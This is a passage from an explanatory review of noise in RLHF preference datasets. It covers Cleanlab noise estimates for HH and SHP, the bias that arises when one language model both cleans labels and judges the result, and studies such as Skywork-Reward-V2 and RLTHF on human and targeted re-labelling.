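Pan and colleagues also estimate how noisy common datasets are. They ran Cleanlab, a software package for confident learning, and divided the number of flagged labels by the total:

| Dataset | Labels | Flagged | Estimated noise rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| PKU-SafeRLHF | 118,251 | 1,702 | 1.4% |
| HelpSteer | 28,264 | 1,013 | 3.6% |
| UltraFeedback | 97,816 | 5,957 | 6.1% |
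| HH | 321,600 | 125,334 | 39.0% |
| SHP | 355,456 | 169,809 | 47.8% |

The total for HH is exactly twice the 160,800 training comparisons that Yeh and Li count in it, so Pan and colleagues probably split each comparison into two responses and labelled the chosen one good and the rejected one bad. They don't say so, but their method needs labels for single responses, and HH has none. SHP also consists of comparisons, while the three datasets with low estimates have a rating or severity level for each response.

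Splitting comparisons into separate "chosen" and "rejected" labels can produce a noise rate of 39% even when the annotator makes no mistakes. Suppose that 22 of 100 comparisons pair a good response with a bad one, 39 pair two good responses, and 39 pair two bad ones, and that the annotator always picks the better response. A classifier that recognises good responses perfectly agrees with both labels in the 22 mixed pairs. In each of the other 78 pairs it contradicts one label, either a good response marked "rejected" or a bad one marked "chosen". That makes 78 of 200 labels, or 39%. Confident learning would flag all of them, because good responses are chosen 61% of the time here and the threshold for the class is about 52%.

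This example doesn't prove that HH is free of errors. The 25% of reversed items in Yeh and colleagues' audit is better evidence, because the re-labellers saw both responses. *Two Minds Better Than One* (2025), which trains two reward models that filter each other's data, cites studies estimating that 20% to 40% of comparisons in open datasets are corrupted. Honest differences of opinion would also fall within that range, since two annotators often disagree on about 30% of comparisons.

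Pan and colleagues did not train a reward model on HH or SHP. They chose the three datasets with low estimates so that they could treat the original labels as correct. We therefore don't know whether ignoring 39% of HH would help or harm a model.

### When a model cleans the data and judges the result

Suppose 100 of 1,000 labels are wrong. A language model flags all 100, but it also flags 100 correct labels because it rates long responses too highly. If the developer reverses all 200 flagged labels, the labels' agreement with the language model rises from 80% to 100%. Their agreement with careful people stays at 90%, because the reversal corrects 100 labels and makes 100 correct ones wrong. If the developer then uses the same language model to evaluate the trained model, the results will probably show a large improvement that people wouldn't notice.

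Using a different judge doesn't fully solve this, because many models score responses similarly. *Skywork-Reward-V2* reports that 16 of the top 20 reward models on RewardBench, a leading benchmark, use the same base model or very similar training data, directly or indirectly. Yeh and Li picked their committee from the RewardBench leaderboard, and one of their additional judges comes from the same developer as a committee member.

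Three results count against this objection. GPT-4o both cleaned data and judged the results in Yeh and Li's study, but it gave the committee's majority method higher win-or-tie rates than its own method on three of the four datasets. Two additional reward models ranked the majority method first in six of eight tests. The Skywork models also improved on benchmarks with objectively correct answers, where matching another model's preferences would not be enough.

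There is much less evidence from human judges. Yeh and Li had people compare answers to 50 HH prompts and report a high kappa between these judgments and GPT-4o's, but don't give the value. Even a perfect sample of 50 leaves a win rate uncertain by about 14 percentage points either way. Yeh and Li also acknowledge that, without correct labels, they can't measure how many errors their methods miss or how many good comparisons they remove. Some of the removed comparisons may represent minority views. Ghafouri and colleagues found that a similar kind of filtering, dropping inconsistent annotators, changed 18.6% of majority verdicts on harm.

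A blind re-check by people would show whether the cleaning corrected real errors or only made the labels agree with a model. The developer can randomly sample 200 comparisons that the cleaning changed and 200 that it left alone, and hide both the old labels and the model's verdicts. Several people judge each comparison and may answer "equal" or "both are bad". If they agree with the cleaning model on most of the changed comparisons, the cleaning corrected real errors. In the example above, they would agree with it on only half, and a sample of 200 would measure this to within about 7 percentage points.

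### Training on comparisons that people re-checked

A limited search found no study that sent flagged comparisons back to people, trained a model on the corrected set, and compared it with models trained after dropping or reversing the same comparisons. The closest is *Skywork-Reward-V2*, whose developers took existing comparisons at random, had either language models or people check them, and added those that passed to the training data. Checks by language models alone improved the reward model by 0.1 points, while human checks improved it by 2.3.

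What the people had to work with made a large difference. In a further test, the same annotators checked three similar sets of comparisons under different conditions:

| What annotators had | Average benchmark score |
|---|---|
| No new comparisons (starting point) | 71.0 |
| The conversation and both responses | 71.4 |
| Also a description of the task and guidelines for the item | 72.1 |
| Also search engines, language models and a strict procedure | 74.2 |

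Before the test, reward models trained on the three sets differed by up to 0.6 points, so the gain of 0.4 from a plain second look could be chance. The full procedure's gain of 3.2 is well outside that range. A developer who sends a flagged comparison back with only the original question may therefore see little improvement in the model. But these annotators could consult language models, so even this result doesn't reflect human judgment alone.

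*RLTHF* (Xu, Chakraborty and colleagues, 2025) tested selective correction, but with simulated people. GPT-4o labelled all the comparisons, and a reward model trained on these labels ranked the comparisons by reward gap. The system reversed the labels that the reward model contradicted most strongly and sent the next most doubtful ones to the simulated people for correction. It then repeated the process with a retrained reward model. The table shows how often models trained with DPO on each set of labels beat a model without preference training, as judged by Claude 3.5 Sonnet.

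| Labels | HH | Summaries of Reddit posts |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o only | 49.2% | 59.2% |
| GPT-4o, random human corrections | 52.5% | 59.8% |
| GPT-4o, targeted human corrections | 58.1% | 62.3% |
| All human | 55.7% | 60.2% |

Targeting used only 6% to 7% as many human labels as full annotation and still gave the best result. However, the "human" answers were labels already in the datasets, so nobody looked at a doubtful comparison again. A reward model had first reversed about 25% of these labels in HH and 20% in the summaries. The experiment is good evidence that it matters which labels a developer corrects, but it did not measure how accurately people would correct them.

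The evidence for human re-labelling of preference data is indirect, and comes mainly from the Skywork tests and studies of other kinds of labels. A direct test would take one set of flagged comparisons and train a separate model after each treatment: keeping them, dropping them, reversing them, and having people re-label them. It would also need a model trained after dropping the same number of comparisons at random. People would then compare the models' answers without knowing which model wrote which. The test would need about 1,100 judgements for each pair of models, not counting ties, to tell a win rate of 55% from one of 50% with a 5% risk of error in each direction.
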